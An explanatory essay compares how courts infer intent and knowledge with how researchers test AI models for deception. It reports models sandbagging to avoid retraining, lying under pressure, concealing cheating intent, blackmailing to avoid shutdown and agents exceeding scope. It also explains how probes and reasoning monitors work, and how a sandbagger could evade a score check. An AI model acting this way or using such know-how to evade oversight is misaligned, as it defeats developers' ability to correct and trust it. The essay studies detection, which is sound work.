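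The average score hides differences that matter to a rule about mental states. A system that scores 3 on everything has the same average as one that scores 4 on purpose, volition and commitment, 3 on coherence and 0 on foresight. The second system could hardly break a rule that requires knowledge of consequences, since it anticipates none. The test also measures how much a system behaves like an intentional agent across many tasks, whereas a breach depends on what the system intended in one of them. The test could help a developer decide which systems need a target with mental elements.

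Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, rejects machine intention for a different reason. Every machine-learning system, he argues, starts from an objective that a human chose, and other people add their own intentions when they select training data, deploy the system, write prompts and supervise it. In his view, the machine's apparent intention is the product of these human ones. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chose the die's shape but not the number rolled, and should answer for the risks it could foresee from that shape. A system's behavior would no longer trace back to human intentions only if the system could replace its objective with one that owed nothing to human input, which Hilbert says no existing system can do.

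Hilbert's method is a workable way to decide who should pay for harm, and it does not depend on any theory of machine minds. It is less useful for predicting what a system will do. The CoinRun agent got its objective from people who wanted it to collect coins, and if the agent does damage on the way, the method correctly traces that damage back to them. But nobody could have predicted from their intentions that the agent would run past the coin. Langosco and colleagues discovered this only by moving the coin.

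## Inferring the state from conduct, words and circumstances

A court cannot rerun events under different conditions to test what a defendant intended or knew. It must decide from one set of events, usually months old. The Third Circuit's *Mental States* (2021), a set of model jury instructions from the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, allows jurors to infer a state of mind from the defendant's words, conduct and circumstances. The trial judge in *Moloney* gave jurors much the same direction.

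Bessie Mundy drowned in a bath in Herne Bay, England, in July 1912. Her husband had told a doctor a few days earlier that she had fits, and the inquest treated her death as an accident. Detectives later learned that she had made a will in his favour that week, that he had just bought the bath, and that he had married her under a false name. Two more women drowned in baths soon after marrying him, and he had arranged insurance on both their lives. In 1915 a jury heard about all three deaths and convicted him of murdering Mundy.

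Most of these facts prove little on their own. Innocent husbands also inherit from their wives and buy baths. The will gave him a motive, but under the Third Circuit's instructions a bad motive alone does not establish guilt and a good one does not disprove it. The purchase and the visit to the doctor look like planning only because of what followed. The false name suggests that he had something to hide, though that might have been bigamy. The repetition was the hardest fact to explain innocently, since the same unlikely accident would have had to happen to three of his wives.

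A tester can easily produce repetition by putting a model in the same situation a thousand times. But if the model misreads an ambiguous instruction, it may misread it the same way every time. The tester has to vary the wording and the setting before the repetition is strong evidence of the model's internal state.

A defendant's words can be as ambiguous as his conduct. In *DPP v Smith*, the driver, Jim Smith, returned to the scene after a policeman had fallen from his car. A constable said Smith told him, "I only wanted to shake him off." Smith denied at trial that he had said this, although it was good evidence that he had not meant to injure anyone. The remark also implied that he knew the officer was holding on, which contradicted his first line of defence.

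### The presumption that people intend the consequences

The trial judge told Smith's jury of a legal presumption that "a man intends the natural and probable consequences of his acts". He said Smith was guilty of murder if a reasonable man in Smith's position would have expected serious harm to the officer. The jury convicted Smith, and the judge sentenced him to death. The Court of Criminal Appeal substituted a conviction for manslaughter and ten years in prison, because the jury had never decided whether Smith himself realised the danger during the drive, which lasted about ten seconds.

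The House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960) restored the murder conviction. Viscount Kilmuir held that once the jury was satisfied that a sane man had deliberately done something unlawful to someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated". One precedent he cited was a 1912 case about a man who strangled his wife. The jury told the judge that they were "unanimously and emphatically" of the opinion that the man did not realise the consequences at the time. The judge applied the presumption anyway, telling them that a man is held to intend the consequences of his act, and sent them back to reconsider. They then returned a verdict of murder.

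In *Smyth v The Queen*, a murder appeal decided a few years before *Smith*, the High Court of Australia warned that any reference to the presumption was "apt to be misleading" where the prosecution had to prove a specific intent. The UK Parliament reversed *Smith* in section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. Under that section, a court or jury is not "bound in law to infer" that a defendant intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of what he did. It must decide whether he intended or foresaw it "by reference to all the evidence". The Commons accepted the clause without a vote, according to Hansard (*HC Deb 26 July 1967 vol 751 cc755-6*).

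In *Woollin*, the House of Lords later separated two rulings in *Smith*. One was that the law deemed Smith to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have. Section 8 abolished that rule. The other was that foreseeing death or serious injury as likely was enough for murder. This concerned the definition of the crime, and the courts took another thirty years to settle it.

American courts reached the same position on constitutional grounds. In 1976, David Sandstrom confessed to killing a woman in Montana but denied having done it "purposely or knowingly", as the charge required. Two mental health experts testified about his state of mind. The judge then told the jurors that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts", and they convicted him.

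In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Montana argued that the instruction only permitted jurors to infer intent, or at most required Sandstrom to produce some evidence of his own. Justice William Brennan answered that nobody had told the jurors this. A reasonable juror could have thought that intent followed automatically from a voluntary act, or that Sandstrom had to prove he lacked it. Either reading relieved the state of its duty to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. American judges have since had to word instructions on inferring mental states carefully. Under the Third Circuit's text, jurors may reason from what an ordinary person would have realised, and they "may find" but "are not required to find" that the defendant realised it too.

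Automated grading can easily turn a permitted inference into a presumption. Suppose a script marks a false answer as a lie whenever the model has given the right answer in another conversation. That right answer is good evidence that the model knew the truth, but in some flagged conversations the user may have supplied an outdated document that changed what the model believed. A script that doesn't check for this treats the inference as conclusive. A juror who hears about such a document can acquit, and to make the same correction possible in grading, the developer has to send flagged answers to a reviewer who sees the whole conversation and has authority to clear them.

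### Weighing the innocent explanation

Investors who sue for securities fraud in the United States must describe facts that create a "strong inference" of an intent to deceive, or a judge will dismiss the case before trial. Congress did not define the phrase, so the Supreme Court set a test in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd* (2007). Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks. Its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, told investors that demand for the main product was growing when, according to the shareholders, he knew it was falling. The share price fell from a high of $67 to $15.87 after the company lowered its forecasts.

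The lower court had asked only whether a reasonable person could infer fraud from the alleged facts. Under Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion, a judge must also consider innocent explanations, and the case proceeds only if the inference of fraud is "cogent and at least as compelling" as any of them. The judge weighs the allegations together instead of discarding them one at a time. The Court agreed with Tellabs that Notebaert's apparent lack of a financial motive mattered, but did not treat it as decisive. An inference of fraud that is only as strong as the innocent explanation is enough for the case to proceed, but at trial the shareholders must show that fraud is more likely than not.

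This is a sensible rule for opening an investigation into a model, because it makes the investigator write down the rival explanations. The model that answered 31 of 100 questions about biological weapons correctly might be ignorant, might have misread the answer format, or might be sandbagging. If every question has four options, guessing gives an average score of 25 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3, so a score of 31 is compatible with a model that knows almost nothing. Guessing would produce a score of 8 or lower less than once in 10,000 attempts, so a model with that score would need to recognise many right answers in order to avoid them, unless a formatting fault was shifting its choices. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect faked memory loss. However, a careful sandbagger would aim for about 25, and the score alone would not reveal the sandbagging.

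### *United States v. Coscia*: proving the intent behind an algorithm

American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering in a market "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs that did this for about ten weeks in 2011. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures, which are contracts for later delivery. A program offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand appear to be growing, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at falling prices. It bought its five contracts at 32750 and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs placed more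 than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

Nobody disputed that he had cancelled nearly all of the large orders. The jury had to decide whether he already intended to cancel them when he placed them, and the prosecution relied heavily on statistics.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of 24,814 large orders | About 52% of his 6,782 small orders |
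| Orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order as a share of average trade | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. His cancellation rate of 99.5 per cent is weak evidence against this argument because it is close to theirs. The comparison between his own orders is much stronger evidence, because he filled small orders about a hundred times as often as large ones in the same market and the same weeks. An exchange official testified that traders normally use one order size with one cancellation rate.

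The other main evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs and testified that Coscia had wanted something that would act "like a decoy" and be used to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or when the small orders had been filled, or as soon as anyone began to trade against the large orders. The last condition is hard to reconcile with wanting the large orders filled. When asked in a deposition why the small orders had no such safeguard, Coscia said, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said the arrangement carried less risk.

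The jury convicted Coscia, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the verdict, accepting that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing but finding that a rational jury could infer his intent from all of it. The judges also distinguished his large orders, which were designed to avoid being filled, from lawful orders that cancel themselves. A trader who places a "fill-or-kill" order, for example, hopes it will be filled, even though it is canceled if no one fills it at once.

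Mukherjee and Chang would infer human intent from an AI system's observable features in much the same way. In Coscia's case, a witness, Jeremiah Park, could connect those features to an instruction. No such witness can explain why a trained model behaves as it does, so a tester can use statistical evidence as the prosecution did but needs a substitute for the testimony.

European regulators need less evidence about the trader's mind. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, an order can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A regulator can impose a fine without proving that the trader meant to mislead, although a companion directive requires member states to criminalise only serious cases committed intentionally. The trader can escape by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with an accepted market practice.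 (Coscia had also settled with regulators in both Washington and London over the same trading, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) notes.)

The European test is easier to apply, but it does not entirely remove the mental element. Whether a large order is a false signal of demand depends on whether the trader wants to trade, so an investigator may still end up asking about the trader's plans. A rule that an AI model must not leave users with a false impression avoids this difficulty, because a tester can compare the impression with the facts.

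### Giving a model a reason to lie or fail

A tester who proposes that a model sandbags to avoid being retrained has to show that the prospect of retraining affects the model at all, because this motive can't be assumed in the way judges assume that people like money. Paired tests do this by giving the model the same task twice and changing only whether lying or failing would benefit it. They are a simple form of the intervention test on which Ward and colleagues based their definition of intent.

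Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran such a pair of tests in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Before taking a multiplication test, a model came across a document. In one version, the document said that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of the model's abilities, and in the other it said that a low score would. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 per cent right when high scores were safe and 34 per cent when they were not. OpenAI's o1 fell from 82 to 62 per cent. Ignorance cannot explain either drop, because the multiplication was equally hard in both versions.

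The model may still have had an innocent reason for the low score, if it took the document as a hint that its users wanted one. A third version could test this by stating that the users want the model's best effort whatever the consequences. If the score stayed low, obedience would be a much less convincing explanation.

Richard Ren and colleagues applied the idea to lying in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which has about 1,500 examples. They first asked each model a factual question several times in neutral settings to establish what it believed. They then asked it the question in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as speaking for an organisation with something to hide. An answer that contradicted the model's neutral answer counted as a lie, while a false answer consistent with it counted as an error. No model they tested was honest under pressure in more than 46 per cent of cases,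 and some that scored well on ordinary tests of truthfulness lied often.

These results support a finding that the models said things they did not believe, which is evidence of the mental element. Whether a statement broke a rule against lying also depends on the rule's other elements, so a tester still has to establish the circumstances. A model that speaks as a press officer because its instructions require it may have the kind of permission that OpenAI's rule recognises, or it may be deceiving a member of the public who has not agreed to it.

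### Written reasoning as a diary

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it for evidence, much as detectives read a suspect's diary. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face described their conduct as out of scope while it was going on, according to reasoning quoted in the lawsuit over the attack.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much such reasoning helps in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, such as by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 60 per cent of the cheating when it saw only the first model's actions, and 95 per cent when it also saw the reasoning. The researchers then penalised the first model in training for reasoning that revealed an intention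 to cheat. Under strong penalties, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention.

A diary is persuasive evidence of its owner's state of mind because the owner expected no one else to read it. Once the owner learns that the police read every page, the owner is writing for the police. For the same reason, a developer who wants to use an AI's written reasoning as evidence should avoid rewarding or punishing what it contains, and should record whether anyone has done so.

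Reasoning can also be incomplete without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

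A model can use a hint in a single step, without writing out its reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a harder plan requires written steps, the model performs worse when it hides them. The models they tested could hide those steps only with considerable help. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of an elaborate scheme than of a passing influence such as a hint.

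Chen's figures show why the absence of an incriminating remark is weak evidence of innocence. American courts restrict the opposite inference, from silence to guilt. In *United States v. Waller* (2011), the Third Circuit reversed a conviction because the judge had told jurors that they could consider statements the defendant had "made or omitted", which invited them to use his silence after arrest against him. That rule protects a constitutional right that a model does not have, so a developer is free to treat an unexplained gap in an agent's reasoning as grounds to look further.

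### Confessions that need support

In 1660 William Harrison disappeared from the English town of Chipping Campden. His servant, John Perry, told magistrates that he had helped his mother and brother murder Harrison, and all three were hanged. Harrison came home in 1662. Stories like this helped to persuade American courts that a confession is not enough by itself to convict. In federal cases since 1954, prosecutors have had to offer substantial independent evidence that the confession is trustworthy. England has no such general rule.

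In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its main answer with a confession, a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke a rule and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

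The 4.4 per cent figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, it failed to report 22 per cent of its breaches (4.4 ÷ 20). If it misbehaved in 5 per cent, it failed to report 88 per cent. A developer who relies on confessions needs to know the share of breaches that go unreported. Many of the missed confessions seem to have occurred because the model was confused and did not know it had broken a rule, which an incentive to be honest cannot fix.

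A model that has learned to agree with its users may also confess falsely to anything they accuse it of, so a tester should sometimes accuse it of things it did not do. Records can corroborate a confession to conduct. If an agent reports that it edited a test file, the file's history will show whether it did. But no such record exists for the claim that it made the edit to deceive its supervisor. The American rule has the same limit, since independent evidence that a crime took place may reveal little about what the defendant was thinking.

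Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan avoided this problem in *Spilling the Beans* (2025) by creating the state themselves. They trained a model to admit factual mistakes, gave it a hidden goal, and questioned it about what it was doing. The training made it much more likely to reveal the goal. Because they had written the goal, they could check each confession against it. Confessions to goals that a model has acquired on its own can't be checked this way, and a paired test is probably the best corroboration available from outside the model.

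### The comparison with talking apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, object to much of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, and enthusiasts thought she had invented a new word. She might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs imitated ones his teachers had just made.

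Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals a model's developers did not intend. Researchers report striking transcripts without showing how often the behaviour occurs, leave out control conditions, and describe outputs in words like "wants" and "pretends" that assume the conclusion. Their prompts sometimes push a model hard towards the behaviour they then report. The critics do not deny that scheming could be a danger, but they want clearer hypotheses and better experiments.

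Much of this criticism is a demand for the kind of evidence Coscia's prosecutors supplied. A single cancelled order would have been an anecdote, but fill rates for more than thirty thousand orders on one exchange allowed a comparison with his own behaviour and with other traders'. The multiplication tests and MASK at least partly answer the objection about controls. They do less to answer the objection about interpretation, because a change in behaviour between two prompts can show that an incentive mattered without showing whether the model had a lasting aim or was completing a story that called for a schemer. Evidence of a lasting aim may not be needed to judge a single run, but it is needed to predict how the model will behave after release.

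### When the model recognises the test

Coscia's trading records were good evidence partly because he produced them while trying to make money, not while taking part in a study of his honesty. Models often take part in such studies, and can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which models were shown a thousand transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a randomly chosen transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group.

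A model's conduct is weaker evidence of its internal state if the model has recognised that it is being tested. It may behave well only because it has noticed the test, or behave badly because it has concluded that the scene is fictional and that it is meant to play the villain. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, reports figures that fit the first pattern. In its scenario, a model had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test.

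Those two groups of runs might also have differed in other ways. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found firmer evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written rule against covert action, and its rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested. When the researchers increased the awareness of testing in the model's reasoning, it acted covertly less often, and when they reduced that awareness, it did so more often. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

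In a paired test, the version with an incentive contains an odd document about retraining, while the version without the incentive may read like ordinary work. If the first looks more like a test, the model may be responding to that rather than to the incentive. A tester can make both versions look equally suspicious by adding an odd but irrelevant document to the second. The tester can also compare the results with records of real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Counting the runs in which the model remarks on being tested also helps, but a model that leaves three hints in four out of its reasoning may also leave out its suspicions.

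## Reading the state from inside the brain or the model

A model's internal activity may represent a situation as a likely test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention one, so investigators have begun to examine that activity. Litigants have offered courts similar evidence about people for about a century. In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of an expert who had tested a murder defendant's truthfulness by measuring his blood pressure. Judges have rejected most such evidence since, partly but not only because they doubted its accuracy.

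### Knowledge and recklessness in a brain scanner

In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish knowledge from recklessness, two of the Model Penal Code's levels of culpability, using brain activity alone. Forty people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of where the brain is most active, decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. A picture showed between one and five suitcases, and the participant would get one at random. Exactly one held valuable contents, which the researchers call contraband. A participant who agreed to carry a suitcase knew that it held contraband if only one was shown, and was aware of a 20 per cent risk if five were shown. A second picture showed ten tunnels, some with guards, to indicate how likely a search was.

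Jones, Montague and Yaffe (2020) report in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* that each participant made 125 decisions about whether to carry contraband, starting each time with an imaginary $6,000. Getting the contraband through added $2,000, getting caught with it cost $4,000, and declining to carry it cost $1,500. Participants took home real money equal to one per cent of the balance from one randomly chosen trial.

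The researchers trained a classifier on scans from trials in which people had agreed to carry a suitcase, and tested it on scans it had not seen. Half the participants saw the guards before the suitcases, and the other half saw the suitcases first. The table shows how often the classifier correctly distinguished trials with one suitcase (knowledge) from trials with each larger number (recklessness), where guessing would be right about half the time.

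| Suitcases in the reckless case | Risk of contraband | Correct, guards shown first | Correct, suitcases shown first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 50% | 55.3% | 32.2% |
| Three | 33% | 79.6% | 35.3% |
| Four | 25% | 75.7% | 34.2% |
| Five | 20% | 71% | 32.1% |

With two suitcases, the result was not significantly better than chance, even in the group where the method worked. This is a problem for courts, because disputes about knowledge tend to concern high risks. The jury in *Woollin* had to distinguish virtual certainty from a substantial risk, and the experiment included no risk between 50 and 100 per cent.

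The effect of the order is harder to explain. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the number of objects on the screen can't fully explain the classifier's success. Vilares and colleagues suggest that people may not work out the risks until they have all the information. Order also affected what participants did. When six of the ten tunnels had guards, those who had seen the guards first agreed to carry a suitcase 40 per cent of the time, and the others 59 per cent. But someone who sees a single suitcase knows what is in it whichever picture came first. The classifier therefore seems to have detected something that accompanies knowledge when a person is ready to decide, rather than knowledge itself.

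Jones and colleagues, who took part in the experiment, argue that the results make the legal distinction look less arbitrary, since the two states can differ in the brain. That is a fair conclusion from a small study. They also point out that the classifier did better than ordinary people, who confuse knowing and reckless characters in written stories about half the time under some conditions. This comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, because it only had to choose between two conditions that the experimenters had set up. They acknowledge that no one could use it on a defendant, because it reads a state only while the person is in the scanner.

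### Why courts kept lie detectors out

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of billing public insurers for more expensive services than his staff had performed. He said he had misunderstood the billing codes, so the case depended on his intent, and he offered a brain scan as evidence. Steven Laken, who ran a company called Cephos, scanned Semrau while he answered questions about whether he had meant to cheat. One scan indicated that he was truthful, and a second indicated that he was lying. Laken attributed the second result to tiredness, shortened the questions, scanned him again and reported that Semrau was telling the truth.

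The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in *United States v. Semrau* (2012). Laboratory studies had reported high accuracy, but nobody knew the error rate in real disputes. Semrau was 63, older than the people in those studies, and the questions concerned events several years earlier. The third scan departed from Laken's own procedure. Laken also conceded that he could not tell whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only whether he had been truthful overall. As a separate ground for exclusion, the court found that the risk of unfair prejudice outweighed whatever the scans could prove.

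Other American judges have taken the same view. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* examined three cases in which a party offered fMRI evidence, and none of the courts admitted it. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* adds that volunteers have no reason to sabotage a test, while defendants may have a strong one. In a 2011 study by Giorgio Ganis and colleagues, fMRI identified every participant who was concealing a familiar date. It identified only a third of them when they used a simple countermeasure, secretly moving a finger or toe as certain unimportant dates appeared.

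The leading polygraph case also concerned knowledge. Edward Scheffer, an American airman, tested positive for methamphetamine and said he had never knowingly taken it. A polygraph examiner found no sign of deception, but a military rule banned all polygraph evidence. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the ban did not violate Scheffer's right to present a defence, because experts disagreed about whether polygraphs were reliable. Four of the eight also reasoned that judging truthfulness is the jury's job and that jurors might defer to a machine. The other four did not join that part of the opinion and doubted that a total ban was wise. *Scheffer* allows courts to exclude polygraph evidence but does not require them to.

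Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b) goes further by barring experts in criminal cases, however reliable, from stating an opinion about whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defence. Congress added the rule in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. Psychiatrists for the two sides had given the jury contradictory conclusions about his mental state.

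*Diaz v. United States* (2024) shows how narrow the bar in Rule 704(b) is. Delilah Diaz drove into California with more than 24 kilograms of methamphetamine hidden in her car, and said she had not known it was there. An agent testified for the prosecution that most couriers know they are carrying drugs. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the rule allowed this testimony, because the agent had given an opinion about most couriers, not about Diaz, and jurors could still decide that she was an exception. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that the testimony helped the prosecution only because it suggested that Diaz herself had known.

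The reason behind Rule 704(b) applies only weakly to developers, because they have no jury whose role they must protect. The distinction in *Diaz* between a class and its individual members is still useful. If 90 per cent of the responses that reach a certain detector score in testing are lies, that figure describes a class of responses, much as the agent described a class of drivers. Someone still has to check whether the flagged response resembles those in the test. The objections in *Semrau* apply almost unchanged, because developers also validate detectors in artificial settings and then use them elsewhere.

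### Training and reading a deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a probe for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For one of their training sets, they wrote pairs of instructions, telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one and a dishonest person in the other. They followed both instructions with the beginning of the same simple factual statement.

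As a language model processes each word or part of a word, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. In this model each list has 8,192 entries. The researchers recorded the lists at one layer and labelled them 1 for the dishonest half and 0 for the honest half. They then fitted a formula that separates the two groups:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights with one entry for each activation, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples labelled dishonest and close to 0 for the others. Suppose a model had only two activations, 1.0 and 0.3, and training produced weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. Then w·h + b would be 2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, and p would be about 0.77.

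To score a new response, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over its words. They set the alarm threshold so that only 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless conversations exceeded it. Then they tested the probe on situations unlike the training pairs, such as a simulated trader concealing insider dealing and a model deliberately underperforming on a safety test. The probe flagged 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. Given one deceptive and one honest response at random, it ranked the deceptive one higher 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the test. The researchers still judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

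A later paper, *Liars' Bench* (2025) by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, tested detection methods, including a probe, on a much more varied collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. The models lie for different reasons, and about themselves as well as about the world. For example, a model may say that it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question when it does. The methods systematically missed some kinds of lie. They did worst where a reader could not tell from the transcript alone that the model was lying, which is where a developer would most want a reading from inside the model.

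A probe may also be detecting what a careful reader could have noticed in the model's text. Avi Parrack and colleagues tested for this in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025) by comparing a monitor that was given only the text with one that was also given the probe's scores. They called the improvement weak but encouraging. This comparison is a good requirement for any detector a developer intends to rely on, because high accuracy alone does not show that reading the model's internal state added anything.

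By 2026, companies were using probes on real work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Probes suit the first layer because they reuse numbers the model already computes, so running them on everything takes little extra computation. An alarm at this layer leads to a closer look, so errors that would be unacceptable in a verdict can be acceptable here.

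Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models, built probes that detect the signal. The title attributes knowledge to the models, but a signal that accompanies cheating might reflect either a representation that the act is cheating or something common in cheating, such as attention to the file that contains the tests. Either would be useful for detecting cheating, but only the first would support a finding of knowledge.

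### Translating activity into text

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance. Anthropic's researchers have built a tool that instead describes a model's activations in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses three copies of a language model. The first copy stays unchanged and supplies the activations, which are lists of numbers. The second receives one of these lists and writes a few paragraphs about it. The third tries to reconstruct the list from those paragraphs alone.

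Training rewards the writer when the reconstruction is close to the original. If the text leaves out something important, the third copy cannot rebuild it, so training pushes the writer to include it. The researchers measure the fraction of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers. A reconstruction that always gave the average list would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

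This procedure does not reward true sentences as such. The writer may include a false detail if it helps the third copy, or at least does no harm. In one case the text referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in what the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually fit the general theme of the real text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. An investigator can check a claim about the input against the transcript, but has no comparable record for checking a claim that the model suspects a trap.

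In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned the suspicion. In real conversations, it was below 1 per cent. The researchers could not check these readings against the model's actual beliefs, which they call "unobservable", but the readings did move in the expected direction, with measured awareness falling when a test was made more realistic. This supports using the tool to compare groups of conversations, but gives less support to a finding about a single conversation.

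In a harder trial, automated auditors had to find the motive that Anthropic had trained into a small model, which did odd things such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who had the tool but no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors without the tool.

Other tools return single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of one such tool in *Circuits Updates*. It applies a fixed calculation at each layer to list the concepts the model is representing there, and it reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version. The list does not show the model's attitude to a concept, which a description in sentences can show, though the description may be wrong.

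Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may catch less. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

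### What the labels record

Measuring how often a detector is right requires cases in which the answer is already known. For a mental state, that answer has to come from something other than the detector, in practice an instruction, the set-up of an experiment, or behaviour.

| Detector | Source of the label | What the detector might have learned instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain classifier for knowledge | One suitcase shown, and the person agreed to carry it | How simple the picture or the decision was |
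| Probe trained on paired instructions | An instruction to pretend to be dishonest | That the model is playing an assigned part |
| Probe trained on answers given under pressure | The answer contradicts one the model gave in a neutral setting | That the prompt applies pressure |
| Probe for reward hacking | The model exploited a flaw in the scoring | That test files are in view |

Vilares and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier's ability is "parasitic" on a common-sense judgement that people who accept the only suitcase know what is in it. Jones and colleagues add that they can't be certain every participant did know. Studies of lie detection by fMRI have the same weakness. In one that Laken co-wrote, volunteers took a watch or a ring from a drawer and then denied it because the researchers had told them to. Someone who lies on instructions deceives nobody, since the researchers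 arranged the lie, and has nothing to fear from being caught.

Field studies of the polygraph don't rely on instructions to subjects, but they do rely on behaviour to determine who is guilty, often counting a suspect as guilty if the suspect confessed. Examiners press for confessions mainly from people who fail the test, so a guilty suspect who passes seldom confesses and is left out of the study. Omitting these misses makes the polygraph look more accurate than it is.

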